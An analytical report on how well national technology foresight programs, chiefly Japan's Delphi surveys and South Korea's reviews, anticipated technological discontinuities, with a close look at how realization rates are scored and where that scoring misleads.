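# How well national technology foresight programs have anticipated technological discontinuities

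## What technology foresight is and how its record can be scored

Technology foresight is the organised, usually state-funded study of long-term developments in science and technology, meant to inform policy. A national program publishes reports, which may list possible developments with the years in which experts expect them, collect early signs of change, or describe what the country might look like in twenty or thirty years. Ministries can use these reports to set research priorities, and companies can use them to plan their own research. Japan has run such a program about every five years since 1971, and much of the evidence on the accuracy of foresight comes from there.

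The eleventh Japanese round is an example of what foresight programs produce. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), part of the ministry of education and science, ran it to supply evidence for the government's sixth five-year plan for science, technology and innovation. According to NISTEP's *The 11th Science and Technology Foresight* (2019), 74 experts in seven subcommittees wrote 702 statements, each describing a research and development goal that they thought vital and expected to be reached by 2050. Such a statement is called a Delphi item (a "topic" in the Japanese reports), and 5,352 people rated the items and estimated when they would be achieved. One item was a cheap electric-car battery that would last as long as the car. Respondents rated its importance at 1.48 on a scale from −2 to +2, and expected the technology to exist by 2029 and to be in use by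 2032.

The Japanese surveys never had just one client. Cuhls (2016), in *Shaping the Future*, writes that the government started them because it saw no strategic direction in the country's science and technology and wanted industry, which did most of the research, to share a long-term vision. The surveys usually affected public spending only indirectly, but there were exceptions. In 1972, for example, ministries used the Delphi results to signal to companies that they should bet on the fax machine. Interest later waned, and a critical evaluation of the tenth round found that policymakers did not know about the foresight work.

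### From RAND to national programs

The core method came from the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) approached about 150 experts, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire; 35 of the 82 worked at RAND. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart, looking up to fifty years ahead. In *Analysis of the Future*, Helmer (1967) described demand for such work from planning agencies that were planning further ahead and wanted analysis in place of "haphazard intuitive gambles".

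Japan imported the method and published its first survey in 1971, with 644 items covering the period to 2000. The oil shock followed two years later. Cuhls writes that forecasting fell out of use in most other countries in the 1970s because forecasters had not seen the shock coming, while the Japanese organisers concluded that they should update their information more often because the future was unpredictable. The second wave of programs came in the 1990s. A chronology by the Canon Institute for Global Studies (2024) dates the programs in Germany and South Korea to 1993 and those in Britain and France to 1994. The German program began by repeating Japan's fifth survey a year after Japan ran it.

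### How the four main methods work

A **Delphi survey** puts a questionnaire to the same experts two or more times, so that they can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Panels of specialists first write the items. The organisers then ask a much larger group how important each item is, when it will happen and what stands in the way. They calculate the median predicted year and the quartiles, which enclose the middle half of the answers, and show respondents these figures in the next round. In Japan, the second-round median becomes the published forecast. NISTEP's 2019 survey had 6,697 respondents in the first round and 5,352 in the second.

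In the RAND study, the range covering the middle half of the panel's answers shrank to about five eighths of its original width over all the repeated questions. For chemical control over heredity, the panel's first median was 1993, and the middle half of its answers ran from 1982 to 2033. Gordon and Helmer then reworded the item, asked for reasons from anyone whose answer was far from the group's, and got a median of 2000 with a range of 1989 to 2015. The narrower range means the panelists agreed more, but it doesn't establish that they moved closer to the truth, and some of the narrowing may have come from the clearer wording alone.

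**Horizon scanning** is a systematic search for early signs of developments that may become important. Signs that are still ambiguous are called weak signals. The Government Office for Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual for British civil servants, divides a scan into five steps: recruit scanners from varied backgrounds, choose sources outside the organisation's usual reading, collect short reports in a common format, analyse them together, and write up the result. Ten scanners who each write a one-page report every week produce sixty reports in six weeks. In a workshop, the scanners plot each development by likelihood and impact.

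Horizon scanning can discard nearly all the items it collects. *Horizon Scanning in Foresight* (Cuhls, 2020) describes a Romanian system in which 17 master's students sorted through 17,000 news items a month as a game. They accepted 2 percent, about 340, as weak signals, and the best 30 were sent to readers. Software can do part of this work, but *Models of Horizon Scanning* (Cuhls, Erdmann and colleagues, 2015) rules it out for any issue that a keyword or short phrase cannot describe. This would often include developments that do not yet have a settled name.

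In a **scenario exercise**, participants describe several different futures and ask what each would require of present policy. The simplest method, described in the Government Office for Science's *Scenarios* (2024), is a two-by-two matrix. The group lists the forces that could shape its field and picks two that are both important and uncertain, such as how fast battery prices fall and how strictly governments regulate cars. Two possible outcomes for each force give four combinations, and the group writes a story about each combination.

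Japan's twelfth round used a more elaborate method, described in 岡村, 小倉 and 黒木 (2025), *第12回科学技術予測調査シナリオ調査*. Forty-six researchers, business people and officials, divided among four themes, met in 14 workshops. For each theme they first agreed on what had changed so far, then wrote scenarios of continued growth, collapse and deep transformation, making twelve in all. They used long-term trends and "wild cards" (improbable events with large effects) in the growth and collapse scenarios, and weak signals and the scientific forecasts mainly in the transformation scenarios. Eight outside experts commented on the drafts and 40 members of the public reacted to them. The original participants then met again to decide what actions the transformation would require.

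A **technology roadmap** is a plan for reaching a chosen technology. Its makers work backwards from that technology to the steps that must come before it, a procedure known as backcasting, then put the steps in order and date them. The plan helps laboratories and suppliers coordinate their work. Because the target is chosen at the start, a roadmap can run late or prove unnecessary, but it is unlikely to reveal a technology nobody had set out to build.

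### Discontinuities, surprises and warnings

People who talk about "missed breakthroughs" often confuse discontinuities with surprises. A discontinuity is a change in a technology that is much larger or faster than the previous trend suggested. It can be identified from measurements over time, without knowing what anyone forecast. A surprise is a development that a particular foresight program did not list, or predicted would be much later or much smaller than it proved to be.

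Space tourism surprised forecasters without a technological discontinuity. Japan's fifth survey, from 1992, expected trips around the earth by 2016. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports that reviewers already judged the item partly realized at the end of 2009. The first paying visitors to orbit flew on Russian Soyuz craft, a design from the 1960s, because Russia had become willing to sell seats.

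Whether a breakthrough counts as a surprise can depend on which survey it is compared with. Dolly the sheep, announced in February 1997, was the first mammal cloned from an adult's body cell, a sharp break from what biologists had managed before. Experts in Japan's sixth survey, who had answered just before the announcement, expected livestock to be cloned from such cells in 2015. But Japan's 1971 survey had forecast that laboratory animals would be reproduced asexually from body cells by 2000. Dolly therefore arrived 18 years earlier than the sixth survey predicted but only three years earlier than the 1971 survey did, allowing for the difference between laboratory animals and sheep.

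If a program flags some developments and leaves others unflagged, and if some prove important and others do not, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Proved important | Did not prove important |
|---|---|---|
| **Program flagged it** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Program did not flag it** | Miss | Correct silence |

Two ratios can be calculated from the table. Sensitivity is the share of ultimately important developments that the program flagged (hits divided by hits plus misses). Specificity is the share of ultimately unimportant developments that it did not flag (correct silences divided by correct silences plus false alarms). A program can reach perfect sensitivity by flagging everything and perfect specificity by flagging nothing, so neither ratio means much alone.

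National reviews mostly count how many items from an old Delphi survey came true. The realization rate is the share of reviewed items later judged to have come true, fully or in part. For Japan's first five surveys, it was around 70 percent.

The realization rate does not measure how many important developments a program missed. Suppose a program listed 100 items in 2000, and reviewers find twenty years later that 70 have come true. Its realization rate is 70 percent. Suppose also that ten developments in the same fields proved important over that period, and that four of them were on the list. The program then had four hits and six misses, for a sensitivity of 40 percent. If nine of the ten had been on the list, sensitivity would be 90 percent, but the realization rate could still be 70 percent. Reviewers who have only the program's list cannot distinguish these cases, because the missed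 developments are not on it. To find them, someone has to compile a second list, of developments that proved important, from a source other than the program.

In the first world, 66 items came true without mattering much. They raise the realization rate even though they are false alarms by the definitions above. Adding safe items to the list also raises the rate. If 100 are added and 95 of them come true, the rate rises from 70 to 82.5 percent, but the list gives no more warning than before.

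Correct silences are even harder to count, because there is no natural limit to the number of unimportant developments a program did not mention. Specificity therefore depends on the size of the candidate pool. The program in the first world raised 96 false alarms. If the pool held 200 candidate developments, ten of them important, the program was rightly silent on 94 of the 190 unimportant ones, or 49 percent. If the pool held 1,000, again with ten important, the same list would make the program rightly silent on 894 of 990, or 90 percent. A specificity figure is useful only if the evaluators fixed the candidates beforehand.

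### Choices that move the score

Even the simple realization rate depends partly on judgment, because reviewers must settle several questions that the original questionnaire left open.

A survey's score depends partly on who judges it. In Japan, the panels that prepare a new survey also review the old ones, as twelve panels did for the ninth. They know the field, which outsiders would not, but they belong to the same community as the people who wrote the items and might judge doubtful cases leniently. The score also depends on when the review takes place. Yokoo found that the share of fully realized items grows as a survey ages, so rates measured after twenty and forty years are not comparable. The fifth survey looked ahead to 2020, but its reviewers judged it in 2009, when some of its forecasts were not yet due.

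Vague wording does more damage. The Japanese reviewers call an item "partly realized" if only part of it has come true, or if it has come true only on some readings. One item from 1992 was that science would clarify the link between thought and the activity of neurons in the brain. The 2009 panel judged it partly realized, but that verdict would probably have been right in any year since 1992. Gordon and Helmer admitted that many of their own questions, perhaps most, were ambiguous, and their questions about machine intelligence show how much wording can affect the answers. They first asked about computers becoming the most significant intelligence on earth, and the upper quartile of the answers was "never". They then asked instead about a machine that could comprehend standard IQ tests and score above a stated mark. The median answer was 1995, with a middle range of 1985 to 2025. When they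 defined "comprehend", the median moved to 1990 and the upper end of the range fell from 2025 to 2000.

Scoring may or may not take dates into account. The review that Yokoo describes did not compare expected with actual years, because it is not always possible to determine when a technology was realized. That is a fair reason, but it means a forecast counts as a success even if the technology arrives two decades late, or two decades early, as livestock cloning nearly did. For a government that wanted warning, a forecast has failed if the technology arrives that early.

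Finally, a reviewer will score many more items as realized if the test is invention rather than wide use. NISTEP now asks experts to forecast two years: scientific and technological realization, when the technical conditions exist, and social realization, when people can use the result as a product or service. The gap may be short, as with the electric-car battery. In the ninth survey, experts expected a drug that stops cancers from spreading to be possible in principle in 2023 but not in general clinical use until 2032.

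### The objection that foresight is not prediction

Many practitioners reject scoring. Cuhls calls direct evaluation of foresight's "predictions" "nonsense". She argues that people do foresight to debate and choose among possible futures, and that forecasts are only material for that debate. Forecasts also change what they describe. If a ministry reads a survey and cuts funding for a development it dislikes, the forecast fails because the survey served its purpose. With the fax machine, officials helped the forecast come true. A realization rate is misleading in both cases, because it counts the first as an error and the second as a successful prediction.

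The organisers in Japan claim benefits that cannot be measured by counting items. They say that researchers have to think about long-term trends every few years, outside experts pass information into government, and people who disagree can work towards a common view on paper without confronting one another. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting* (1977) made an earlier version of this argument, proposing to judge forecasts by how well they help planners distinguish genuine uncertainty from avoidable uncertainty.

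Much of this is right, and it is a good argument against treating the median year of a Delphi item as a promise or a realization rate as a grade. A country may also benefit from foresight in general ways, even if every item on its list was wrong. For example, its officials may know whom to call when something unexpected happens.

But practitioners also promise more than debate. Cuhls and colleagues define horizon scanning as a search for early signs of potentially important developments, and count early warning among its purposes. The Government Analysis Function's *Horizon scanning and futures thinking tools for government analysts*, guidance for the British civil service, states that these methods do not aim to predict the future, but also that regular scanning helps departments "avoid surprises". Both statements can be true, because a department can prepare for a development without predicting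 when it will happen. However, it cannot make specific preparations for a development that appears in none of its scans or scenarios. If a ministry tests a policy against four scenarios, it learns how the policy fares in those four, but the test gives no protection against a development that none of them include.

A program that disclaims prediction still needs to be scored, but by a different standard. It should have included the development among the futures it considered, early enough for someone to act, even if it did not give the right year or think the development likely. Gordon and Helmer did not claim even that much for their own experiment. They wrote that a study like theirs "cannot hope to uncover the unexpected, spectacular, unanticipated breakthroughs".

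## Japan's reviews of its own Delphi forecasts

Japan is the only country with an unbroken series of national Delphi surveys, according to Yokoo, so its forecasters can check decades of old forecast items against events. They first did this in the early 1990s, when the items from 1971 were about twenty years old, and did it again with each new survey up to the ninth. Another review followed in 2022. In the first review, 64 percent of the items had come true fully or in part, compared with about 70 percent in the two largest later reviews. But most of these successes were only partial, and the share of items that came fully true fell sharply while the total stayed steady.

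### How the reviewers worked

NISTEP published the first review in *The 5th Technology Forecast Survey* in November 1992. The review covered 530 of the 644 items in the 1971 survey. These were the items that experts had expected to be realized before 1991, plus any expected later that had already been realized. The reviewers judged 64 percent of them fully or partly realized and found considerable differences between the survey's five sections.

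This selection rule biases the score upward, because an item expected in 1995 is counted as a success if it arrives early and is otherwise left out.

The review made with the ninth survey covered the 4,320 items in the first five surveys. According to NISTEP's *The 9th Science and Technology Foresight* (2010), the organisers split the items by subject among the twelve panels that were preparing the new survey. Each panel had a leader and about ten members, who judged the items in their own areas as of the end of 2009 and gave reasons. Earlier panels had reviewed the first four surveys in 2004, and the new panels reopened those verdicts only where they saw a need. NISTEP kept every 2004 verdict of "realized". The panels had to cover the old items in one round of meetings in January 2010, at which they also discussed the first results of the new questionnaire.

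The five surveys scored 72, 69, 74, 69 and 69 percent. NISTEP had again counted items expected after the review date only if they had already come true, but this rule had little effect. Experts had expected 922 of the fifth survey's 1,149 items by the end of 2009 and the other 227 later. The reviewers counted all 922 and the 73 later ones they judged at least partly realized. Without those 73, the fifth survey's rate falls from 69 to 67 percent.

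For the most recent review, NISTEP hired the Institute for Future Engineering, a Japanese research foundation. The institute's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022) covered 1,596 items from the three surveys of the 1990s, the fifth to the seventh. Of these, 1,065 came from the seventh survey and 384 had appeared only in the sixth. The other 147 were items from the fifth survey that the 2009 panels had judged unrealized.

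The institute's staff first searched press releases and news articles for evidence that each item had come true. They sent the items they could not settle objectively to NISTEP's network of experts in an online questionnaire. People with experience of earlier foresight rounds then checked the verdicts and decided the open cases, either in meetings organized by field or in interviews. This procedure was better than the one used in 2009 because a verdict of "realized" now had to rest on evidence a reader could look up, or at least on more than one person's opinion.

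*Evaluation of long-term perspectives on S&T* (Kurogi and Yokoo, 2023), a review for NISTEP, found that about 70 percent of the forecast items had fully or partly come true.

The 2022 figure is not quite comparable with the earlier ones, because the 147 items from the fifth survey had already failed once. The rate for the remaining 1,449 items would be about 77 percent if all 147 failed again, and about 67 percent if all of them had come true since 2009. The institute also counted an item only once if the seventh survey had repeated it from the sixth, whereas the 2009 totals include every repetition. Yokoo's list of unrealized items has seven entries for preventing the spread of cancer. They come from the second through fifth surveys, three of which included it in two fields. Six of the seven were overdue by the end of 2009, so this one unsolved problem could count as six failures.

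### How much of the total is partial success

The 2009 totals cover 4,052 items. The panels judged 864 (21 percent) fully realized, 1,984 (49 percent) partly realized and 1,204 (30 percent) not realized. Seven in ten of the successes were therefore partial. The realization rate for the five surveys is 21 percent if only full successes count, 46 percent if partial successes count as half, and 70 percent if they count in full. For the fifth survey alone, the corresponding rates are 10, 39 and 69 percent.

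Partial successes are hard to weigh because the category covers both items that have come true only in part and items too vague to settle. The Institute for Future Engineering used much the same definition in 2022, including a subcategory for unclearly defined items that have come true "to some extent".

The same foundation, the Institute for Future Engineering, had earlier compared the five surveys using the verdicts reviewers reached roughly twenty years after each. Its *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) shows how the mix of verdicts changed from survey to survey. The table lists its percentages beside those for the end of 2009, which are calculated from NISTEP's counts.

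| Survey | Fully, after about 20 years | Partly | Not | Fully, end of 2009 | Partly | Not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 28 | 36 | 36 | 35 | 36 | 28 |
| Second (1977) | 21 | 63 | 16 | 29 | 40 | 31 |
| Third (1982) | 20 | 51 | 29 | 25 | 49 | 26 |
| Fourth (1987) | 16 | 55 | 29 | 17 | 52 | 31 |
| Fifth (1992) | 10 | 58 | 32 | 10 | 60 | 31 |

The share of items that had come fully true after twenty years fell from 28 percent for the first survey to 10 percent for the fifth. The share that had come true at least in part still rose slightly, from 64 to 68 percent, because more items had come partly true.

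### Why fewer items came fully true

Age explains part of the 2009 gap between the first and fifth surveys, since the first survey's items had had 38 years to come true and the fifth's only 17. But it explains less than half, because the first survey's full successes rose only seven points, from 28 to 35 percent, in the two decades after its first review, while the gap in 2009 was 25 points. Some of the growth with age may also come from the review procedure. NISTEP kept the "realized" verdicts of 2004, so the number of full successes in the first four surveys could not fall between 2004 and 2009.

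To explain the decline, the Institute for Future Engineering sorted the items by how soon experts had expected them. Near-term items made up 24 percent of the first survey, 32 percent of the second, 27 percent of the third, 13 percent of the fourth and 2 percent of the fifth. Their near disappearance fits the second half of the decline, when full successes fell from 20 to 10 percent. It doesn't fit the first half, because near-term items became more common between the first and second surveys while full successes became rarer.

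A rough calculation shows that the explanation fits badly. Suppose that 10 percent of the longer-term items in every survey came fully true within twenty years, as in the fifth survey, which had almost no near-term items. The first survey's overall rate of 28 percent would then mean that about 84 percent of its near-term items came fully true. If the second survey's near-term items had done equally well, 34 percent of all its items would have come fully true, but only 21 percent did.

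The institute also attributes the decline to later surveys having more items about the widespread use of a technology. Adoption depends on prices, laws and habits as well as on engineering. Reviewers also find it hard to say when use has become wide enough, so they often choose "partly realized". Such items made up 19 percent of the first survey, 25 percent of the second and 31 percent of the third, then 26 and 27 percent of the next two. Their share therefore grew during the first half of the decline, the part that near-term items cannot explain.

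However, this change is too small to explain much of the drop in full successes. Even if reviewers had judged no items about wide use fully realized, the rise in such items from 19 to 27 percent would have lowered the share of full successes by about three points, from 28 to 25 percent. Items that called for a scientific explanation, which are also hard to complete, rose from 1 to 6 percent. Even with these included, the possible effect is less than five of the eighteen points.

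The judging may have changed too, since each twenty-year review had different panels. The second survey gives some idea of how much that matters. Reviewers in 1994 found 16 percent of its items unrealized, but by the end of 2009 the panels put the figure at 31 percent, even though technologies rarely disappear once realized. The 1994 reviewers may have left out items that were not yet due, and adding those later would raise the unrealized share. But if they covered the same proportion of items as the first survey's reviewers had, they found about 450 full or partial successes among some 540 items, while the 2009 panels found 444 among 645. In that case, the 2009 panels must have overturned some of the earlier verdicts even if every added item had failed, and they probably overturned many.

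Two groups of experts can thus differ by perhaps ten points or more on the same list. Most differences between surveys in the total realization rate are no larger than that, so they are weak evidence of a trend. The share of full successes fell by more, and it fell from each survey to the next, so the decline is unlikely to be only noise. But later panels may have applied a stricter definition of "realized". Testing this would require one panel to judge a shuffled sample from all five surveys without knowing which survey each item came from. The reviewers did not do this, and most of the early decline remains unexplained.

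### Forecast years

The 2009 reviewers did not compare forecast years with actual years, so it remains unknown whether the median forecast is usually too early or too late. It is also unknown whether about half of all developments arrive between the quartiles, as they should if the range of answers is a fair measure of uncertainty, and whether the second round of the questionnaire moves the median closer to the actual year.

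NISTEP's counts for the fifth survey do allow a crude test. They show how the items expected by the end of 2009 fared compared with those expected later:

| Expected | Fully or partly realized by end of 2009 | Not realized | Share realized |
|---|---|---|---|
| By end of 2009 | 618 | 304 | 67% |
| 2010 or later | 73 | 154 | 32% |

The forecast years were somewhat informative, since items with earlier dates were about twice as likely to have come true. But they were far from precise. A third of the items forecast to arrive by the time of the review had not done so, and a third of those forecast for later had already arrived, at least in part.

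Another reason for caution is that the dates varied little. NISTEP notes in its report on the fifth survey that experts expected about 80 percent of all items between 2001 and 2010. A guess of 2005 for every item would have been within five years of the experts' median for about four in five, so a ministry can't learn much from such dates about which technology will come first.

NISTEP draws a more favourable conclusion from the first three surveys, whose thirty-year forecasting periods had ended or nearly ended. More than 80 percent of the items that experts had expected within 15 years came true at least in part. The share was about 70 percent for items expected after 16 to 20 years, about half for 21 to 25 years, and somewhat above 30 percent for 25 to 30 years. NISTEP takes this as evidence that forecasts for the near future are more accurate.

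Experts may well forecast near-term developments better, but the comparison favors near-term items because they had longer to come true late. A 1971 item expected in 1980 had another 29 years to come true, while one expected in 2000 had only nine. Without the dates when items actually came true, it is impossible to separate better forecasting from the effect of the extra time.

The forecast date for a way to prevent the spread of cancer kept moving later. The second survey, in 1977, gave 1993. According to Yokoo, later surveys gave 1999, 2002 and 2007 (the earlier of the two answers where two fields had the item), and the ninth survey gave 2023. Over those 33 years, each of these surveys put the goal 13 to 17 years away. Yokoo notes that forecasts normally fall 15 to 20 years after the survey. For a problem nobody knows how to solve, such a date may reflect little more than the experts' belief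 that it can be solved.

### Differences between fields

Which fields did best depends on whether partial successes count. The figures below, from NISTEP, cover seven of the fifth survey's sixteen fields and are percentages of the items reviewed.

| Field | Fully | Partly | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life science | 7 | 80 | 87 |
| Environment | 7 | 80 | 87 |
| Communications | 34 | 33 | 67 |
| Health and medicine | 2 | 60 | 62 |
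| Information and electronics | 16 | 43 | 59 |
| Space | 4 | 54 | 58 |
| Energy | 27 | 30 | 57 |

Life science and the environment lead if partly realized forecasts count as successes. If only fully realized ones count, communications is far ahead, energy rises from the bottom of this table to second, and life science drops to the level of the environment, a little below the average of 10 percent. In an even more extreme case, from the fourth survey, the panels judged 93 percent of environmental items at least partly realized but only 3 percent fully realized.

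The difference in scores between communications and biology probably reflects how each field writes its items as well as the skill of its forecasters. Communications items more often named a device or a capacity, which either exists or does not. Many biology items were about explaining something, such as ageing or emotion, and reviewers can call an explanation partly complete at almost any time.

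Still, fields that depend on large installations did badly in most of the surveys, and transport and energy had low total rates throughout. The worst case was energy in the second survey, which experts answered a few years after the oil shock had drawn attention to the subject. By the end of 2009, only 31 percent of that survey's energy items had come true, fully or partly.

The reviewers also compared the results with how important experts had considered each item at the time. NISTEP found in all five surveys that the more important items were more likely to have come true at least in part, and suggests that this was because researchers and funders gave them priority. However, the Institute for Future Engineering, which looked at full successes separately, found that many of the most important items in the first survey remained unrealized. Few items in the fifth survey were fully realized,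 but those had high importance scores, so the institute argues that the quality of the successes had improved even as their number fell.

The institute's argument has some merit, because someone who wants warning of major changes cares more about the importance of the realized items than their number. But experts gave these scores before the technologies existed, so a high score shows only that they expected a development to matter.

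### Why items failed

About 30 percent of the items in each survey remained unrealized in 2009, whether the survey was 17 or 38 years old. Yokoo infers that these items either cannot be achieved within a few decades or no longer interest anyone. The panels chose a reason for each failure from five options: technical problems, social problems, cost, the arrival of an alternative technology, and low need.

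Technical problems were the most frequent reason for the failures, and became more common with each survey. For example, experts had expected an HIV vaccine in 2003 and products made with room-temperature superconductors in 2008. In medicine and health, technical problems accounted for more than three quarters of the failures across all five surveys. Cost mattered more in energy, transport, construction, space and the sea. It was the obstacle to mining minerals from the deep seabed, which experts had expected by 2006.

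Some forecasts failed for reasons other than technology. The fifth survey forecast that by 2001 Japanese surgeons would transplant organs about as often as surgeons in Europe and the United States. The panels attributed this failure to social problems, and gave the same reason for why no disposal method for high-level nuclear waste was in use. Low need was a common reason for failure in the early surveys, especially for forestry and leisure topics in the second. Yokoo found that topics that failed for this reason had tended to receive low importance scores in the original surveys, which suggests that the experts already had some doubt about demand.

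Failures caused by an alternative technology are the most relevant to missed breakthroughs, because a technology did arrive, but not the one the experts had described. Yokoo reports that this was the reason for around 30 percent of the failures in the fourth and fifth surveys, and that it was most common in communications. Examples include a worldwide ISDN network (a digital form of the telephone system), which Japanese users would be able to access automatically by 2004, and car navigation with a fibre-optic gyrocompass. In both cases the experts correctly foresaw a need but tied the forecast to a technology that lost out to an alternative.

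These items and the HIV vaccine count the same in the realization rate, although they would call for opposite responses from a government. If a technical obstacle has delayed a technology, a ministry can wait or pay for more research, but if a rival technology has overtaken it, the ministry may be investing in the wrong thing. The list of alternatives is also the closest thing in the reviews to a list of surprises, but it can include only developments that displaced something the experts had named. Yokoo acknowledges that the surveys may have missed important technologies altogether.

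### Items that came early

In the fifth survey, the panels found that 73 items experts had expected only in 2010 or later had already come true at least in part. Life science accounted for 29 of these, or 63 percent of its 46 items with such late dates, compared with 24 percent in all other fields combined. The panels found one early item out of 19 in space, two out of 20 in energy, and none out of ten in particle physics.

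NISTEP attributes the result in life science to breakthroughs that brought developments forward. Yokoo agrees that the field is prone to breakthroughs and considers the Delphi method generally unsuited to predicting discontinuous advances. Yokoo also blames stereotyped thinking, because experts assume that anything in biology must take a long time. If that is right, a government should be wary of forecasts of slow progress in such a field, because they may reflect habit more than knowledge of the obstacles.

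The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because 68 of the 73 early items were only partly realized. Of the 29 early items in life science, only two were fully realized: the growth of a complete animal from embryonic stem cells alone, and the sequencing of all the DNA in the human chromosomes, which experts had expected in 2010.

The sequencing of the human genome is the clearest discontinuity on the list, but the review understates how early it came. The international sequencing project announced its completion in 2003, seven years ahead of the forecast. The reviewers had not recorded the year each forecast came true, so they could measure only from the date of their review, the end of 2009, which makes the genome about a year early.

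The same limitation affects Yokoo's list of thirteen items that came true "more than five years earlier than expected". All thirteen had forecast years of 2015 or later, and the genome is not among them. Nine are from life science or medicine, including a direct brain-computer interface, gene therapy for many hereditary diseases, and the use of knowledge about ageing to slow it. The panels judged all thirteen only partly realized, and four are wholly or partly forecasts that science will clarify something.

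One of the thirteen concerns artificial intelligence. In 1992 the experts forecast that by 2017 someone would develop AI technology that "mimicks the thought process in the brain". By the end of 2009 the panel considered this partly realized.

It is unclear what the panel had in mind when it judged the item "partly realized". In 2009 no program could hold a sensible conversation on an arbitrary subject, and the success of neural networks in image recognition that set off the present wave of AI was three years away. The item's wording was ambiguous enough to allow the verdict. It could be read as requiring only a loose resemblance to the brain, which simple artificial neural networks had achieved in the 1950s, decades before the experts wrote the item. It could also be read as requiring a machine that reasons about as broadly as a person, and nothing in 2009 came close to that.

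This verdict counts as much as the sequencing of the genome in the fifth survey's total. In 2022, after a decade of rapid progress in AI, the Institute for Future Engineering chose items for a later review. From the fifth survey, it took only those that the 2009 panels had judged unrealized, so the item on machines that think like the brain was excluded unless a later survey had repeated it.

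## Checks of national forecasts in Britain, Germany, Austria, Korea and Finland

Several governments copied Japan's survey in the 1990s, but few went back to check the results as Japan did. Park, Hong and colleagues (2011), in *유망기술 후행평가에 관한 연구*, a Korean paper on re-examining lists of promising technologies, found that only the Japanese and South Korean planning institutes had compared forecast items with events. Evaluators in Austria, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands and Britain had mostly studied how the programs worked. Brandes (2009), in *The UK technology foresight programme*, had assessed the expert estimates from the British program, so another Korean paper, *기술예측결과로 도출된 아이템의 재평가 방법*, overstates the case in claiming that nobody in Europe had tried to review the items themselves.

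According to POST, the British parliament's science office, the government launched the program in 1994 to tie public spending on science more closely to wealth creation and the quality of life. The organisers dropped the Delphi survey in the second round, which left little to check beyond the first survey. *Review and Analysis of National Foresight* (2003) describes a shift from setting research priorities towards a "forward thinking culture". Without a second survey, a reviewer cannot tell whether a pattern in the first one was typical.

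### South Korea's check of its first two surveys

South Korea modeled its surveys on Japan's. The first, in 1994, had 1,174 items covering 1995 to 2015, and the second, in 1999, had 1,155 covering 2000 to 2025. The Korea Institute of S&T Evaluation and Planning (KISTEP), which now runs the program, reviewed both before it began the fourth survey and published its review in *제4회 과학기술예측조사* (2012).

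In the first half of 2010, expert committees in eight fields classified the items that respondents had expected by 2010 as realized, partly realized or not realized. Choi and Choi (2015), in *Foresight for Science and Technology Priority Setting in Korea*, describe a middle category much like Japan's, which also included ambiguous items. The committees excluded only about ten items from each survey as impossible to judge. But KISTEP reports that many items were unclear or gave no quantities, so many of the vague items were probably classified as partly realized.

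The table compares the Korean results, in percent, with those for Japan's fifth survey. The Japanese column leaves out items expected after the review date, to match the Korean rule.

| | Japan, 1992 survey | Korea, 1994 survey | Korea, 1999 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items judged | 922 | 1,109 | 615 |
| Years from survey to review | 17 | 16 | 11 |
| Fully realized | 10 | 42 | 43 |
| Partly realized | 57 | 30 | 28 |
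| Not realized | 33 | 28 | 29 |

The realization rates are close, at 67, 72 and 71 percent, but Korean reviewers judged about four times as large a share of the items fully realized. The comparison therefore depends far more on how partial successes are counted than on the rule for choosing items, which changes the Japanese total by only two points.

The kinds of items on the lists may explain part of the gap in full successes, but not much of it. Only 7 percent of the items judged from Korea's 1994 survey were about the widespread use of a technology, compared with 27 percent of the items in Japan's fifth survey. Even if all of Japan's full successes had come from the other 73 percent of its items, only about 14 percent of those would have been full successes.

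The Korean forecasts also had a shorter horizon. About half of the 1994 items were expected within ten years, while experts in Japan's fifth survey expected most of theirs in nine to 18 years. Of the Korean items expected after more than ten years, 61 percent came true at least in part, a lower share than for the Japanese items overall. A fair comparison of long-range forecasts might therefore put Japan ahead.

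The two countries may also have been forecasting different things. KISTEP defined practical use as the first commercial use in Korea, so a forecast could come true there years after companies elsewhere had solved the technical problem. This was probably common, because the government was trying to catch up with the richest economies in the 1990s. Even in the fourth survey, Choi and Choi report, experts put Korea's technology at an average of 63 percent of the leading country's level. A forecast of when Korea will catch up is useful to a Korean ministry, but it is easier to make than a forecast of something nobody has done, and it is weaker evidence of whether experts can foresee a discontinuity.

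Finally, the Korean committees may have been more generous than the Japanese reviewers. Two Japanese panels could disagree by ten points on the same list, and nobody has had Korean and Japanese reviewers judge the same sample.

The ranking of fields also changes from country to country. In Japan's fifth survey, life science had one of the best total rates and energy one of the worst. In Korea's 1994 survey, energy was near the top at 86 percent and biotechnology near the bottom at 59 percent. KISTEP points out that 96 percent of the biotechnology items were long-range, and this explains most of the shortfall. If those items had done as well as items with the same horizons in all fields, their rate would still have been only 62 percent. These rankings are therefore a poor guide to which sciences are predictable.

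The Korean results also give only mixed support to the Japanese finding that important items come true more often. In the 1994 survey, KISTEP found little relation between how important experts rated an item and whether it came true. The relation was clear in the 1999 survey, where 78 percent of the items rated above 80 out of 100 came true at least in part, against 53 percent of those rated 21 to 40.

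### How far off the dates were

The Korean committees compared the forecast year with the actual year for each fully realized item, which gives their review a great advantage over Japan's 2009 review. For the 1994 survey, 53 percent of these items arrived within three years of the forecast, 27 percent missed by four to six years, 13 percent by seven to ten, and 7 percent by more than ten. For the 1999 survey, the figures were 44, 30, 16 and 11 percent.

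These percentages cover only technologies that had arrived by 2010, because the others have no actual year to compare with the forecast. They therefore leave out the forecasts that were most clearly too optimistic. Of all 1,109 items judged from the 1994 survey, only 22 percent came fully true within three years of the forecast. The share for the 1999 survey was 19 percent. KISTEP did not compare the experts' forecasts with a simple rule, such as giving every item the same year, so it is hard to know how much skill these figures reflect.

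KISTEP's table doesn't separate early arrivals from late ones, but a minimum number of early ones can be calculated from the dates of the 1999 survey. Its forecasts started in 2000, and the 2010 review covered only items expected by then, so a late arrival could miss by at most ten years. The committees found 29 items that had missed by 11 years or more. All 29 must have been early, and the technologies must have existed by 1999, when the survey came out.

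Forecasts for another 41 items were off by seven to ten years. An item could be that late only if its forecast date was 2003 or earlier, and just 22 items expected before 2005 had come true even in part, so at least 19 of the 41 were early. Together with the 29, at least 48 of the 264 fully realized items, or 18 percent, arrived seven or more years before the experts expected them.

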